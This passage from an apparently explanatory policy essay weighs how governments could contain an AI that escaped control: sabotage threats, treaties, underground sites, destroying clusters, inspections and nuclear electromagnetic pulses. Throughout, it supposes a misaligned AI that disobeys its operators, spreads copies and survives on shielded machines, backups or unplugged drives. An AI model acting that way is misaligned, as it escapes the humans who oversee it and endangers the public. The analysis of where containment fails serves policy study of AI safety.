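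They are skeptical of a voluntary moratorium because militaries want some of the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of cheating. The draft treaty tries to address these problems with inspections and an explicit threat of force. Both the treaty and the plan that relies on rivalry therefore depend on governments believing that somebody would attack a dangerous project.

That threat might stop a government from starting such a project, but it does little to contain an AI that is already out of control. The AI no longer obeys that government, and sabotaging the next training run leaves the finished model running. A foreign government would probably learn of the problem only after copies had spread. It could usually get a faster and safer response by asking the host country to isolate the site. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to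 China, which would be useful for such requests.

States could try to protect their data centers by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that a project could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, while insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. The UAE was nevertheless considering underground sites after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. For containment, depth matters only if the operator refuses to help, because a willing operator can unplug a cable underground as easily as anywhere else.

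### Escalation, mistakes and lost services

Attacking another country's data center could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can reduce this danger by making clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack. They also want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from reckless governments and to build large data centers far from cities. Scher and colleagues left remote siting out of their treaty, partly because they think a data center can probably be shut down without much harm to the people nearby.

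Clear rules would help, but the two countries might still disagree about the facts. A government whose company had lost control of an AI might not know it yet, or might deny it, and outsiders would struggle to prove the loss of control. The strikes on AWS are weak evidence of how a country would respond in peacetime, because Iran and its targets were already in a wider conflict.

Mistakes also do more damage than with isolation or a power cut because nobody can undo them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 would cost around $3.1 billion. If officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the cluster holds a dangerous AI, destroying it is justified only if, were the AI dangerous, this would prevent at least $31 billion more harm than switching the cluster off. When the operator cooperates, cutting the power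 and then replacing the drives prevents nearly as much harm as destruction. Destruction is easier to justify when the operator refuses to cut the power and nobody else can.

Inspections could reduce mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand access to each other's data centers, and spare those that only run services for consumers. Inspections would work better for a site devoted to training than for a cloud data center, where a misaligned AI may be running in a building that also stores a bank's records.

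Customers can limit their losses by keeping backups in another region, as most affected customers in the Gulf apparently did. But a backup could also contain the AI's instructions, and destroying the original site would make this harder to check because investigators would lose the logs and drives they could compare the backup with.

### Electromagnetic pulse

An electromagnetic pulse is the only physical measure that could damage hardware whose exact location nobody knows. In a RAND paper, Vermeer considers producing such pulses by detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The pulses would induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground, which could disrupt or destroy electronics.

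A single detonation could affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area would get only a weak pulse. The field would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The necessary pauses between detonations could give an AI time to respond.

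Even at full strength, the pulse's effect on computers is very uncertain. The peak field could induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, enough to ruin small components. A building with metal siding and no windows would weaken the field inside by a factor of ten, and masonry and concrete would also weaken it considerably. Many modern devices have some protection against static electricity, which would help against the pulse too.

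Vermeer points out that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. A pulse might therefore destroy TV boxes in ordinary homes but fail to stop a highly capable AI running on a frontier cluster. The pulse would be more likely to damage the power grid, but a data center could keep running on its own supply. Damage also depends partly on whether a device is on at the time, so a dormant copy on an unplugged drive might survive.

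The attack would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight it. That seems doubtful, because defenders would lose much of their own power, communications and computing, while an AI might recover from shielded machines or backups. The attack would also have to avoid provoking a nuclear war. The launches would look like a nuclear first strike to any government that had neither agreed to the plan nor believed the explanation, and Vermeer warns that even partner countries might respond with nuclear launches of their own.

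Vermeer left conventional strikes out of the analysis because they would be hard to carry out globally. If the targets are few and known, an electromagnetic pulse is unnecessary, and Vermeer suggests cutting power to a group of data centers or a region instead.
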